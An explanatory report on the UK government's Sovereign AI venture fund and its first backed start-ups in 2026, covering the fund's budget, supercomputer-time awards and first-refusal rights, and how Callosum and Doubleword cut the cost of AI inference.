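# The first companies backed by the UK's Sovereign AI fund, April 2026

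## What the UK announced on 16 April 2026

Sovereign AI is a £500 million British government venture fund for young artificial intelligence (AI) companies with roots in the UK. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, launched it on 16 April 2026 at the London headquarters of Wayve, a British developer of self-driving technology, and the government named the fund's first seven companies the same evening. The fund bought a stake in Callosum. The other six, Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey, received time on national supercomputers. Ineffable Intelligence, which builds AI that learns by trial and error, became the eighth company on 27 April.

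### Where the fund came from and who ran it

The fund originated in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, launched in January 2025. It is part of a wider £2.5 billion commitment to AI and quantum technology, according to City AM's *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund as Kendall backs ‘British winners’*.

Officials disagree about when the unit itself was set up. In September 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described it as already established in a written answer to Parliament, *Sovereign AI Unit* (Narayan, 2025), with its main funding due the following April. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the unit, gives November 2025 in its annual report. Before it had its full budget, the unit put £8 million into OpenBind, a drug discovery consortium, and £5 million into the Encode fellowship. The £5 million figure comes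 from a letter by Lord Leong, a government whip in the House of Lords (Leong, 2025). The letter is dated January 2025, which is almost certainly a mistake for 2026, since Leong calls the unit a year old.

James Wise and Joséphine Kant, both venture investors, led the fund at its launch. Wise, the chair, is a partner at the London investment firm Balderton. Kant, the head of ventures, previously worked at Y Combinator, an American investor in very young companies. A managing partner joined them soon afterwards. The fund takes shares in companies through British Technology Investments Ltd, which the government already owned. Narayan (2026) explained in *Sovereign AI Fund* that an investment committee makes the great majority of decisions under authority from that company's board.

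Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* reports that Andy Burnham scrapped DSIT on his first day as Prime Minister. Kendall left the government. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) dates the announcement that AI policy would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, to 21 July 2026. Responsibility for the fund itself is somewhat less clear. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet from 22 July, assigns AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and help for start-ups to the business department, but does not mention Sovereign AI. Raconteur, a business magazine, described the fund's governance as split between the two. The Cabinet Office was publishing the fund's news by 3 August and still was in November, when it issued *Sovereign AI and British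 Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

### What ministers said it was for

Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, argued that Britain "must be an AI maker, not just an AI taker", for both prosperity and national security. British policymakers have long worried that technology companies start in the UK, then sell early or move abroad when they need large investments. The government wanted to keep these companies' expertise and profits at home, and to rely less on a few foreign technology firms.

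Kendall argued for a new kind of public body that could act quickly. Passing a law can take a year, Kendall told the audience, and the Online Safety Act took about eight. Kendall said Sovereign AI would move as fast as private investors. It would also offer things that private investors cannot, such as supercomputer time, visa decisions within one working day and up to ten free visas for research staff. Companies registered abroad that wanted to become British could have their legal fees paid. Kendall said the fund had made two direct investments by the night of the launch, but the government named only Callosum.

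The government's spokesperson told the House of Lords on 1 June that the fund was not meant to replace foreign cloud providers or make the UK fully self-sufficient, according to Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). Asked whether the fund would pay for a British model to match those that France, South Korea and others are funding, the spokesperson listed priority areas but did not promise to fund one.

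### How a venture fund works

A venture fund buys shares, or equity, in young companies that are usually too risky for a bank to lend to. The shares make the fund a part-owner. Suppose a fund puts £5 million into a company that both sides value at £45 million beforehand. With the new cash the company is worth £50 million, and the fund owns a tenth of it. The fund can lose the whole £5 million if the company fails, but a tenth would be worth £100 million if someone later bought the company for £1 billion. In practice the fund would get less than that, because a company issues new shares each time it raises money, which reduces the percentage that existing shareholders own.

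Many investments of this kind fail, so a fund needs a few very large successes to pay for the rest. This is why Wise told the launch audience that every company "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success" (Tech.eu, *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”*, 2026). A grant carries no such condition, since the government does not expect the money back. The law firm Bristows draws the same contrast in *State capital meets supercomputing*, noting that Sovereign AI invests in the hope of a return for the taxpayer.

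Sovereign AI usually invests in start-ups at the seed and Series A stages, Tech.eu reported, sometimes leading a funding round (which generally means negotiating the terms) and sometimes joining one that another investor leads. The seed round is typically a start-up's first substantial one, and Series A follows once the company has some results to show. Before investing, investors carry out due diligence, a check of the company's finances, technology and legal position. Some private investors had predicted that a government fund would be slow at this. In response, Wise described a company whose founders the team met on a Monday, with due diligence on the Tuesday and a decision on the Wednesday. One quick deal is weak evidence of how the fund normally works.

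### Why supercomputer time counts as backing

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train the model, a computer runs it on an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished model on new inputs. A developer pays for most of the training before it has a product to sell, and pays for inference every time somebody uses the product. Inference is a growing share of the cost of using AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

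A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples, but developers can also train foundation models on DNA sequences.

Both training and inference run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw computer images. Drawing images and running AI models both require many similar, simple calculations at once. Training a large model can occupy hundreds or thousands of GPUs for weeks, so a start-up may be unable to afford to test a promising idea. The government owns some of these machines through the AI Research Resource, a network of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. It can let a company use them without buying shares in it, although in several cases the fund also secured first refusal on a future investment.

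### The seven companies

The descriptions below condense those in the UK government's press release for the launch, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, for instance by writing a program, running it and fixing the errors.

| Company | What it makes | Form of backing |
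|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Software that makes different kinds of AI chip work together | Equity investment |
| Prima Mente | Foundation models of biology for tackling diseases such as Alzheimer's | Supercomputer time |
| Cosine | AI coding agents for defence, national security and regulated industries | Supercomputer time |
| Cursive | AI agents that keep learning from use after their release | Supercomputer time |
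| Doubleword | Software for running trained AI models cheaply on private infrastructure | Supercomputer time |
| Twig Bio | A foundation model for designing microbes that manufacture useful ingredients | Supercomputer time |
| Odyssey | World models, which predict how a scene changes over time | Supercomputer time |

On its website, Sovereign AI lists five priority sectors:

- Compute and infrastructure, which takes in new types of chip and the software that coordinates them.
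- Foundation models, especially new designs and training methods that do not need the budget of a technology giant.
- Health and life sciences, where the fund is counting on the National Health Service's data and clinical trial networks.
- Scientific discovery, meaning tools for work such as designing materials and proteins, or for automating laboratories.
- Trust, safety and assurance: testing and monitoring AI systems so that hospitals, banks and armed forces can rely on them.

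Cosine is hard to categorise because defence has no heading of its own here. For its grants programme, Sovereign AI uses much the same five areas and adds "Defence and National Security".

### How the £500 million divides

It is unclear how much of the £500 million can go into shares, because the launch press release also mentions a "£282 million offer" to support research and development (R&D) without specifying whether it is part of the total. If it is, £218 million is left for shares and everything else.

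It is probably included in the £500 million. Narayan (2026), in a second answer titled *Sovereign AI Fund*, told Parliament on 8 June that the fund was backed by around £500 million and combined equity investment with public compute, R&D funding and procurement. The department's budget also supports this reading. For the financial year 2026–27, DSIT (2026) set aside £49.8 million for Sovereign AI under "financial transactions", the Treasury's category for loans and share purchases. The fund's grants programme runs over four years, and four years at £49.8 million would come to £199 million, close to £218 million and well short of £500 million. This is only a rough check, because new funds often start slowly and British Technology Investments has a separate £60 million line in the same budget that may include money for Sovereign AI.

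The June answer and the budget deserve more weight than two descriptions that suggest the whole £500 million is for shares, because the wording of both is loose enough to fit either reading. In March, Narayan (2026) called Sovereign AI a government venture capital fund with £500 million "to invest in strategically significant UK AI companies". Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* says the grants programme "sits alongside our fund".

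The R&D money has two main parts. One is the grants programme, which pays for shared datasets and automated laboratories. It opened with £9 million and could grow to £160 million over the four years if the government approves the larger version. The other is a procurement scheme, in which public bodies pay companies to develop technology that the state needs. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), published in August, gave the scheme's budget as £100 million. The budget was £180 million by 2 December, when the Cabinet Office announced the first contracts.

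The two parts add up to £260 million with the August figure, not far below £282 million, and to £340 million with the December figure. Either ministers have found new money since April or the equity pot has shrunk, perhaps to £160 million, and these documents don't show which. Supercomputer time could reduce the pot further, since the government expected to allocate tens of millions of pounds' worth in 2026 and has not said clearly whose budget covers it. £218 million is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the money the fund had for shares at launch.

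UK AI start-ups raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025, according to a DSIT statement quoted by Computer Weekly. The fund's £49.8 million for its first year is less than one per cent of that. At the £5 million to £10 million per investment that Tech.eu reported as typical, £218 million would pay for about 22 to 44 investments, or fewer if the fund keeps money back for companies it already partly owns. Critics compared these amounts with the billions going to American firms. Wise replied that a cheque of this size can still change a young company's course, and that the fund would introduce founders to bigger investors when they needed them.

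## What being backed meant: shares, supercomputer time and first refusal

The government counted a company as backed if Sovereign AI had bought shares in it or given it time on a national supercomputer. At the launch, the fund had bought shares in one company and given computing time to six others. Its stake in Ineffable Intelligence brought the total to eight, the number given in the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. The fund owned shares in only two of the eight.

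The fund had probably already backed eight companies at launch. Kendall mentioned a second, unnamed investment that evening, almost certainly Ineffable, which she described eleven days later as the fund's second direct investment.

The government and the fund both say six companies received supercomputer time, but some reports add Callosum as a seventh. Quantum Zeitgeist's *UK Launches £500M AI Fund, Backs First 7 Startups* lists all seven companies as recipients. The University of Bristol, which runs the machine, lists Callosum with the other six directly under a sentence about computing time in *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, but that sentence separates Callosum from the "6 further startups" getting access. Callosum may have been able to ask for time later, since the fund offers it to companies it invests in.

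### Shares

Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups* advertises equity investments of up to £10 million on "market terms", meaning the fund expects to pay what a private investor would pay for the same shares. The maximum was apparently £20 million at first, the figure reported by 150sec, a technology news site, and Boardwave, a network for software executives.

Market terms also matter legally, because British law restricts subsidies to businesses. A company that sells shares to the state at the price a private investor would pay has not received a subsidy. Free supercomputer time is different, because no private supplier would normally give it away.

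The government does not disclose how much the fund paid for either stake because it considers such figures commercially sensitive. According to government guidance to journalists, a typical investment is £1 million to £10 million, a range too wide to show how much of a company the fund is likely to own. In a company worth £1 billion, for instance, £5 million would buy only 0.5%.

Other terms were unclear at launch. Bristows pointed out that national investment funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country, and that nobody yet knew whether Sovereign AI would do the same. According to Boardwave, the fund's equity deals may also include a right of first refusal on later funding rounds.

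### Supercomputer time

The other six companies received an allocation on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which lets them use a set number of GPU-hours free of charge. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, so a company with 500,000 GPU-hours could run 1,000 processors for three weeks, or about 230 for three months.

A company that receives supercomputer time worth millions of pounds without paying for it has received a grant in kind, even if the fund picked it for strategic reasons. Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026) says "This is not a grant programme" and describes the awards as "targeted infrastructure deployment". But Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who answered for the fund in the House of Lords on 1 June, spoke of "grant-funded compute allocations", according to the debate transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). Yang Li, a co-founder of Cosine,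 also called his company's award a grant.

The fund's own labels add to the confusion. Sovereign AI's *Frequently asked questions* has separate entries for a "Portfolio Company" and a "compute recipient". But the fund described all seven companies in the portfolio section of its website under the title "Our first investments", even though only Callosum was an investment in the usual sense.

Sovereign AI gave the six companies a total of over 3 million GPU-hours. It estimated that the time was worth £14 million, which works out at about £4.70 an hour. The average award was about 500,000 hours, worth £2.3 million. Cosine received 500,000 hours on Isambard-AI, according to EU-Startups' *Britain puts €573 million on the table* (2026).

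Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Running nothing else, it would take about 23 days to deliver 3 million GPU-hours, so the awards took up roughly six per cent of its annual capacity. That is far more than a start-up could get through the ordinary routes. Rapid Access, the AIRR route meant for small companies, is limited to 20,000 GPU-hours. The Innovator route, which closed in January 2026, went up to 150,000.

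The fund had advertised up to 1 million hours per company, and the six companies received about half of that on average.

The £14 million is probably closer to the commercial price of the computer time than to its cost to the state. The University of Bristol describes Isambard-AI as a £225 million facility, which works out at a little under £1 per GPU-hour over five years of constant use. Electricity, staff and idle time would raise that figure, though probably not as far as £4.70. The fund has a reason to use the commercial price, since it shows what the award saved the company. The lower figure is a better measure of what the government gave up, unless the machine was full and the six companies displaced other users.

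### How the fund chose the six

The companies applied through an open call that began in March 2026. Applicants filled in a form describing their project and how much computing it needed, 150sec reported. The fund then invited some of them to complete formal checks with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes much of the government's research money. The call had been open for less than seven weeks when Kendall named the six companies.

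Applicants had to show that they did substantial AI research and development in the UK. The fund then judged them on four criteria, which Sovereign AI lists on its website:

- Strategic relevance: whether the work adds to a capability that the UK wants to have.
- Technical quality, including how ambitious the research is.
- Scaling potential, meaning a believable path from the project to a large business.
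- Material compute need, or whether the project really requires a supercomputer.

The last criterion rules out some otherwise good companies. A start-up that mainly needs salespeople, or that builds its product on another firm's model, could be strategically important but have little use for half a million GPU-hours. The UK government said the awards went where access to large-scale infrastructure was "the binding constraint on progress".

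The government did not say in its announcement how the fund weighed the criteria against each other, who scored the applications or how many companies had applied. 150sec argued that a body spending taxpayers' money should be more open about how it chooses. Other users of the same supercomputers go through a more visible process. Under the UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and officials sorted the proposals into three tiers and could use a partial lottery to decide between them. The Sovereign AI Unit's 2025 pilot for university and public-sector researchers used an independent panel of AI researchers, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). A fund that wants to move as fast as private investors has an obvious reason to avoid peer review, but without it outsiders cannot easily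 check whether the fund picked the strongest applicants.

#### Subsidy and copyright rules

All AIRR awards must comply with the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which limits how far public bodies can favour particular businesses. For the open access call, the government complies by capping the free computing time as a share of the project's total cost. For a small company, the cap is 70 per cent for industrial research, which is aimed at finding new knowledge that could lead to a product, and 45 per cent for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. For medium-sized companies, the caps are 60 and 35 per cent.

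If a small company receives £2.3 million of computing time, the average for the six, a 70 per cent cap means the whole project must cost at least £3.3 million. The company would have to find about £1 million itself for things like software development. With a 45 per cent cap, it would have to find about £2.8 million. It is unclear whether the six faced the same caps, because the Act applies to them but the percentages come from the rules for a different route. They could have faced caps despite Sovereign AI's promise of "fully funded access", since a company could get the computing time free and still have to pay for the rest of the project.

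The companies must also obey copyright law. AI developers often train models on books, articles and pictures without the owners' permission, and on 1 June Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the Lords, asked whether the fund would refuse to support companies that train on British copyrighted work without a licence, even if they do so abroad. Lloyd did not give that assurance, replying that supported companies should comply with "applicable UK law" and that companies with computing awards must respect copyright "while undertaking that funded activity", according to Parallel Parliament. On a narrow reading, the condition on the six covers only what they do with their supercomputer time, not a model that one of them had already trained overseas.

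### The doubling in June 2026

By London Tech Week in June, the fund had received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is about 22 times what the six companies got. Meeting those requests would take all of Isambard-AI nearly 17 months. At £4.70 an hour, the time would be worth around £315 million, probably more than the fund had for buying shares.

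These requests are weaker evidence of need than they seem, because computing time through the fund is free. A company has little reason to ask for less than it might use, and some applicants would presumably have bought far fewer hours at the commercial price. Still, the average request was about 335,000 hours, well below the advertised maximum, so most applicants evidently did not just ask for as much as they could.

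The fund responded by doubling the computing time available to the start-ups it supports, but did not give the new total in hours. When the call opened, Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* had put the value of start-ups' access at around £20 million a year. If the fund doubled that amount, the new total would be £40 million a year, or roughly 8.5 million GPU-hours at the April valuation, which is about an eighth of what the applicants wanted.

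The government plans to expand the AIRR at least twenty-fold by 2030, and Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) promised another £250 million in credits for commercial cloud computing from later in 2026. In the meantime, the fund has closed its first round of applications.

### First refusal

In return for the computing time, most of the six companies gave the fund a right of first refusal. Such a right generally lets its holder match an outsider's offer before the recipient accepts it. Here it applies to new shares, so when a company next raises money, the fund can ask to invest before the company gives the place to someone else.

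The government's press release calls these agreements "Right of First Refusal (ROFR) investment options", a term that combines two different rights. An option in the strict sense lets its holder buy at a price fixed in advance, while a right of first refusal normally gives no discount. Both differ from what investors call a pro rata or pre-emption right, which lets many existing shareholders buy enough new shares to keep their percentage of the company.

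An invented example shows how much the difference is worth. A company has 10 million shares. An outside investor offers £10 million for 2.5 million new shares at £4 each, which values the company at £40 million before the investment. Afterwards there will be 12.5 million shares, worth £50 million. The table compares what three holders could do, assuming that the right of first refusal covers £2 million of the round and that the option had been agreed a year earlier, when the shares were worth £2.

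| Right | Price per share | What the holder can buy | Value at £4 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First refusal over £2 million of the round | £4 | 500,000 shares for £2 million | £2 million |
| Option at a fixed price of £2 | £2 | 1 million shares for £2 million | £4 million |
| Right of a 10 per cent shareholder to stay at 10 per cent | £4 | 250,000 shares for £1 million | £1 million |

The holder of the option makes £2 million on paper straight away. The fund uses its right of first refusal to buy 4 per cent of the company at full price. The existing shareholder goes from 1 million shares to 1.25 million and so keeps 10 per cent of the company instead of falling to 8 per cent. That shareholder's right would have been useless to the fund, which owned no shares in the six companies.

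If the company does badly and the new shares cost only £1, nobody would use an option to buy them at £2. The right of first refusal would still let the fund invest at £1, though it might not want to.

#### What the agreements probably require

The government probably used "options" loosely, to mean that the fund may choose whether to invest, since nothing in the announcements suggests a fixed price. Kendall said the deals apply when the companies "raise their next round". EU-Startups described the Cosine deal as an option to take part in the company's next funding round, which sounds like a right to invest alongside others rather than replace them.

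On that reading, a company does not have to raise money, but if it decides to, it has to tell the fund, show it the terms and give it time to respond. The fund can then invest on those terms or decline.

The announcements leave out several terms that would decide how much the agreements are worth:

- how much of the round the fund can take
- how long it has to decide
- whether the right ends after one round or on a particular date
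- whether it applies if someone buys the whole company instead of investing in it.

The first of these matters most to other investors. Negotiating a funding round takes weeks, and an investor may not bother if the state can step in at the end and take the entire deal. A right to a small part of the round would deter few of them. In April, Bristows was unsure how other investors would react to the fund's terms.

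The government said the agreements would ensure that "the public captures value from the deployment of national resources". That description is generous, because a right of first refusal earns nothing by itself. The public gains only if the fund later invests its own money at the going price and the shares then rise. The right gives the fund a chance to invest, which is valuable when a company is so popular that it turns investors away, but worth little when the company is struggling to find any. Shares, or a true option, would have given taxpayers a more direct return on the £14 million of computing time, but would also have made the offer less attractive to founders.

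#### Which companies signed

Kendall counted five first-refusal deals, while the press release gives only "a number of the recipients". The two accounts are consistent if five of the six recipients signed. Kendall did not name the companies, but the descriptions in the speech point to three: Prima Mente, which works on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, Cosine, which sells to the defence sector, and Cursive, whose agents learn from use.

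Quantum Zeitgeist adds Doubleword and Odyssey, which leaves Twig Bio as the only company without an agreement. The site is a weak source and appears to have been wrong about Callosum's computing time, but its list is probably right because it matches Kendall's total and descriptions. The government has not explained why Twig Bio would be the exception.

### Visas and other extras

The fund also offers help that does not count as backing by itself. At launch, the government promised fast visa decisions and free visas to "every company receiving investment". Taken literally, that covered Callosum and Ineffable but not the six companies given computing time.

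The fund has since clarified the offer, and may have widened it. According to its website in late November 2026, Sovereign AI will reimburse visa costs for the companies it owns shares in, once the investment is complete. Companies with other kinds of support, including computing time, can also qualify if they meet further "strategic eligibility criteria". The scheme covers the application fee, the employer's sponsorship charges, the surcharge migrants pay towards the health service, and the extra cost of a fast decision. It applies only to research and development jobs in the UK.

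The fund's remaining support is mostly introductions. It offers to help companies find useful public data, including health data, and to raise regulatory obstacles with the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government body that tries to speed up approval of new technologies. The fund also runs the grants and procurement schemes, which companies have to apply for separately. A company that wins a procurement contract keeps the intellectual property in what it develops, and the fund gets no shares in the company.

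## Making AI cheaper to run: Callosum and Doubleword

Callosum and Doubleword both write software that makes inference cheaper. Callosum splits a job across different AI models and kinds of chip. Doubleword gets more output from the chips a customer already has, mostly by running many requests together and delaying work that can wait.

### Why inference costs so much

Deloitte estimated that inference would take up about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023 (cited in Kahn, 2026, *Startup aiming to break Nvidia’s strangehold on AI data center workloads*). One reason is the spread of agents. A chatbot can answer a question with one request to a model, while an agent may make dozens, usually sending a growing record of its work each time.

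AI models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that a general request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. For agents, it assumes 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens and the same 1,000 output tokens.

Chips have also become more expensive to rent. The price of a one-year rental of an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, rose 40 per cent in five months, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Doubleword's *Bringing Up DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD MI300X* (2026).

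Even so, selling a model's output can be very profitable. Jamie Dborin (2026), in *What is a Megawatt Worth?*, estimated that selling tokens generated on Nvidia's newer GB300 chips typically brings in three to ten times as much as renting the chips out at around $6 an hour. Dborin co-founded Doubleword, so has an interest in the answer. If the estimate is right, a company that runs models more efficiently has plenty of room to undercut its rivals.

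### What happens to a single request

Suppose somebody sends a model an 8,000-token report and gets back a 1,000-token summary. The model has 40 billion parameters, each stored in one byte of memory, and runs on a single Isambard-AI chip.

The model first reads the report, a stage called prefill. Because the whole text is already there, the chip can process all the tokens at once. It fetches the parameters from memory once and does about two operations per parameter for each token, or 640 trillion in total. *Throughputmaxxing*, by another Doubleword founder, Fergus Finn, measured Isambard-AI's chips sustaining 583 trillion operations a second, so reading the report takes about 1.1 seconds. Fetching the parameters takes only a hundredth of a second, so the speed of the chip's arithmetic determines how long prefill takes.

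The chip keeps some of its intermediate results for each token in a part of memory called the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole report for every word of the summary.

The model then writes the summary, a stage called decode. It can only write one token at a time, because each depends on the ones before. For every token, the chip must fetch all 40 billion parameters again, along with the cache. At about 4 trillion bytes a second, that takes roughly 10 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds, so the chip spends almost 99 per cent of its time waiting for memory. Writing the summary takes about 10 seconds, nine times as long as reading the report, although the summary has an eighth as many tokens.

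Commercial models are often larger than this one and run across several chips, and many use only some of their parameters for each token. But prefill still mainly needs fast arithmetic, and decode mainly needs fast memory.

#### Why different chips suit different stages

GPUs can do both jobs. They combine fast arithmetic, plenty of memory and fast links to other GPUs, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. But a GPU's processing cores and main memory are on separate pieces of silicon, so the parameters have to cross between them repeatedly. Cerebras, an American chipmaker, avoids this by putting computing and memory together on one very large chip. Its machines can generate thousands of tokens a second, much faster than any GPU that SemiAnalysis has tested, according to that firm's *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*.

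One idea is to process the prompt on one kind of chip and generate the answer on another. Engineers call this disaggregated inference, and it already works with two groups of identical GPUs. The first group processes the prompts and sends each finished cache over the network to the second, which generates the answers.

The operator has to divide the chips between reading and writing in proportion to the chip time each takes. If a request needs *t*ₚ seconds of chip time for reading and *t*_d for writing, the share assigned to reading should be *t*ₚ / (*t*ₚ + *t*_d). With one second of reading and three of writing, a quarter of the chips should be assigned to reading. The right share changes during the day, for instance when many people upload long documents in the morning.

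Finn argues in *The case for disaggregated LLM serving* that splitting the stages is never worse than keeping them together if the operator has enough traffic to divide the chips cleanly, a network that can carry the caches, and a way to follow changes in demand. The network is often the easiest requirement to meet. In Finn's example, a recent Nvidia chip reading at full speed produces 5.3 gigabytes of cache a second, and its network card can carry 50.

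The scale required is a harder problem. The Chinese developer DeepSeek ran one of its models in groups of 32 GPUs for reading and 320 for writing, so an operator would need thousands of GPUs to get the proportions right. Finn also noted that few operators use different hardware for the two stages, partly because no good chip built only for writing is widely available.

### Callosum: choosing the model and the chip together

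Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg founded Callosum after meeting as PhD students at Cambridge, where they studied how the brain combines specialised circuits. They think AI should work in a similar way, with many different models and chips instead of one large model on thousands of identical GPUs. The company is named after the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain.

Its service, Tailored Inference, breaks a task into steps, sends each step to a suitable model, and runs each model on the chip that handles it most efficiently, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI workload optimization startup Callosum raises $100M* (2026). An agent that pays invoices, for example, might use a small, cheap model to read the amount on each page and a large one to decide whether an unusual invoice looks fraudulent. The small model could run on an ordinary GPU and the large one on a Cerebras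 machine.

These choices affect each other. A very fast chip may make it affordable to run a small model on a problem ten times, which could work better than running a large model once. Callosum therefore chooses the workflow, model and chip together. The research paper *Efficient and Scalable Agentic AI with Heterogeneous Systems* (2025) also argues for running agents on a mixture of hardware, including cheaper and more expensive chips from the same maker.

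#### What the performance claims rest on

Callosum's published results show far smaller improvements than the UK government described in April 2026. The government said the company's software was "unlocking orders-of-magnitude improvements in performance and cost". One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the plural suggests at least a hundredfold improvement.

| Announced | Task | Compared with | Claimed result |
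|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Complex work, such as operating a computer | The same work on identical chips | Twice the accuracy, seven times the speed, a quarter of the cost |
| August 2026 | Agents in financial services | One leading model on ordinary GPUs | Four times the speed, 70 per cent lower computing cost, 10 per cent better task success |
| August 2026 | Some inference tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model | 3.7 times the speed, better output |

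In a conference talk, *Scaling the Next Paradigm of Heterogeneous Intelligence*, Callosum engineer Adrian Bertagnoli (2026) reported that a system running on Cerebras chips was seven times cheaper and five times faster on OOLONG, a test of how well models work with long texts. The system used a recursive language model, which writes small programs to search a long text instead of taking it all in at once. Bertagnoli also reported that a web-browsing agent combining a small model for reading images with a larger one was more accurate, faster and cheaper.

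The best of these figures is a factor of seven, so "orders of magnitude" is better read as a hope for the technology than a description of results. All the figures come from the company or its staff.

More seriously, the results do not show how much the mixture of chips contributes, because the financial services test changed both the models and the chips. Suppose an agent normally uses an expensive model for every step, and Callosum's software sends 80 per cent of the work to a model that costs a tenth as much. The bill falls by 72 per cent without any change of chips. A fairer test of the company's central idea would run the same models and workflow twice, once on GPUs alone and once on mixed hardware.

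Achterberg accepts that a single model is fine for simple problems, and told Kahn that the gains in accuracy come on tasks with many different steps, where one model is not always the best choice for every step. That is plausible, but it is a reason to use several models rather than several kinds of chip.

#### Funding

Callosum raised $10.25 million in February 2026, or £7.5 million according to UKTN's *First investment from the UK’s £500m Sovereign AI fund announced* (2026). Plural, a European venture fund, led the round. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, gave the company a grant but did not buy shares.

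On 20 August the company announced a further $100 million. Atomico, a London venture firm, led the round, and Plural, the American investor DCVC and Sovereign AI took part. AlbionVC's *Callosum raises $100m seed round to build the Intelligent Systems layer* calls it one of the largest seed rounds ever raised in Europe. *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper* (Dina, 2026) says the company did not disclose its valuation. Callosum was reported to be in talks to raise up to $100 million in May, a month after the government named it, so it is hard to tell whether the state's backing helped bring about the round.

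Sovereign AI probably promised to buy shares in April and completed the purchase in August. The August announcement describes the new round as making the fund's April commitment "official", and Narayan referred to the fund's "plans to invest" at that time.

Callosum plans to spend the money on staff, technology and partnerships with chipmakers. Its partners include Cerebras, Rebellions in South Korea and Axelera in the Netherlands. It is also working at an ARIA laboratory with hardware from Oriole Networks and Lumai, which use light instead of electricity to move or process data. This work helps explain the fund's interest, since new kinds of chip are easier to sell if customers can use them without rewriting their software. The fund later also backed chip companies directly.

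### Doubleword: more output from the same chips

Meryem Arik, Jamie Dborin and Fergus Finn founded Doubleword in London in 2021 as TitanML. Dborin and Finn were researchers at University College London, where they found that methods from their work on quantum machine learning could also speed up ordinary AI models, according to Dawn Capital, an investor in the company. The company first helped businesses run models on their own computers, and now also sells inference as an online service.

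#### Batching and compression

The most important technique is batching. In the earlier example, the chip spent almost all its time fetching parameters to write one token for one person. It could instead fetch them once and write one token for each of 50 people. It would still have to fetch each person's cache separately, so every step would take longer, but much less than 50 times longer.

Compression means storing the parameters less precisely, for instance in half a byte each instead of one. The chip then has less to fetch, leaving more memory for other users' caches. Too much compression makes a model less accurate. Doubleword's first product, in 2022, used a related method called pruning, which removes parts of a model. The product made thousands of versions of a model in different sizes, so customers could choose the balance between accuracy and speed.

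The table extends the earlier example, using £4.70 per GPU-hour, the value the fund put on supercomputer time. Each person's cache takes up 0.76 gigabytes, based on Finn's figure for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The costs cover only writing the answers.

| Set-up | People served at once | Tokens per second for each | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size parameters | 1 | 98 | £13.30 |
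| Full-size parameters | 50 | 51 | 51p |
| Half-size parameters | 50 | 69 | 38p |
| Half-size parameters | 90 | 45 | 32p |

Batching cuts the cost to about a twenty-sixth, while each person's answer takes only twice as long. Halving the parameters cuts the cost by another quarter at the same batch size. It also raises the number of people whose requests fit in the chip's memory from about 70 to 100, which makes the last set-up possible.

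Once writing is this cheap, reading is the larger expense. Reading the thousand reports behind a million tokens of summaries, at 1.1 seconds each, costs about £1.43. An operator can avoid much of that cost by keeping the caches of texts that recur, such as the long instructions an agent sends with every request. Doubleword advertises an average cache hit rate of 93 per cent. If 93 per cent of the tokens in these reports were already in a cache, reading them would cost about 10p. The company also reorders waiting requests to make cache hits more likely.

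Dborin's *ZeroDP* describes another of the company's techniques, which deals with duplicate parameters. Operators often run identical copies of a model on neighbouring GPUs, which wastes memory. The technique moves parameters off a GPU and brings them back over a fast link just before they are needed, leaving more room for caches.

#### Work that can wait

A real-time service needs enough chips for its busiest moments, so many are idle at other times. If the chips are busy only half the time, each token costs twice as much, and the 32p in the table becomes 64p. Jobs that can wait, such as summarising an archive, can fill the quiet hours. The operator can also group them into large batches and run them on rented spare cloud capacity, which is cheap because the owner can take it back.

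Many AI companies already offer about 50 per cent off for customers who can wait up to a day. Arik (2025) argued in *Costco of Inference* that the discount should be much bigger, because those companies run delayed work on systems designed for speed. Arik said Doubleword was four times cheaper than real-time services and twice as cheap as rival batch services. Customers could choose a time limit of one hour or 24 hours, and would get their money back if Doubleword missed it.

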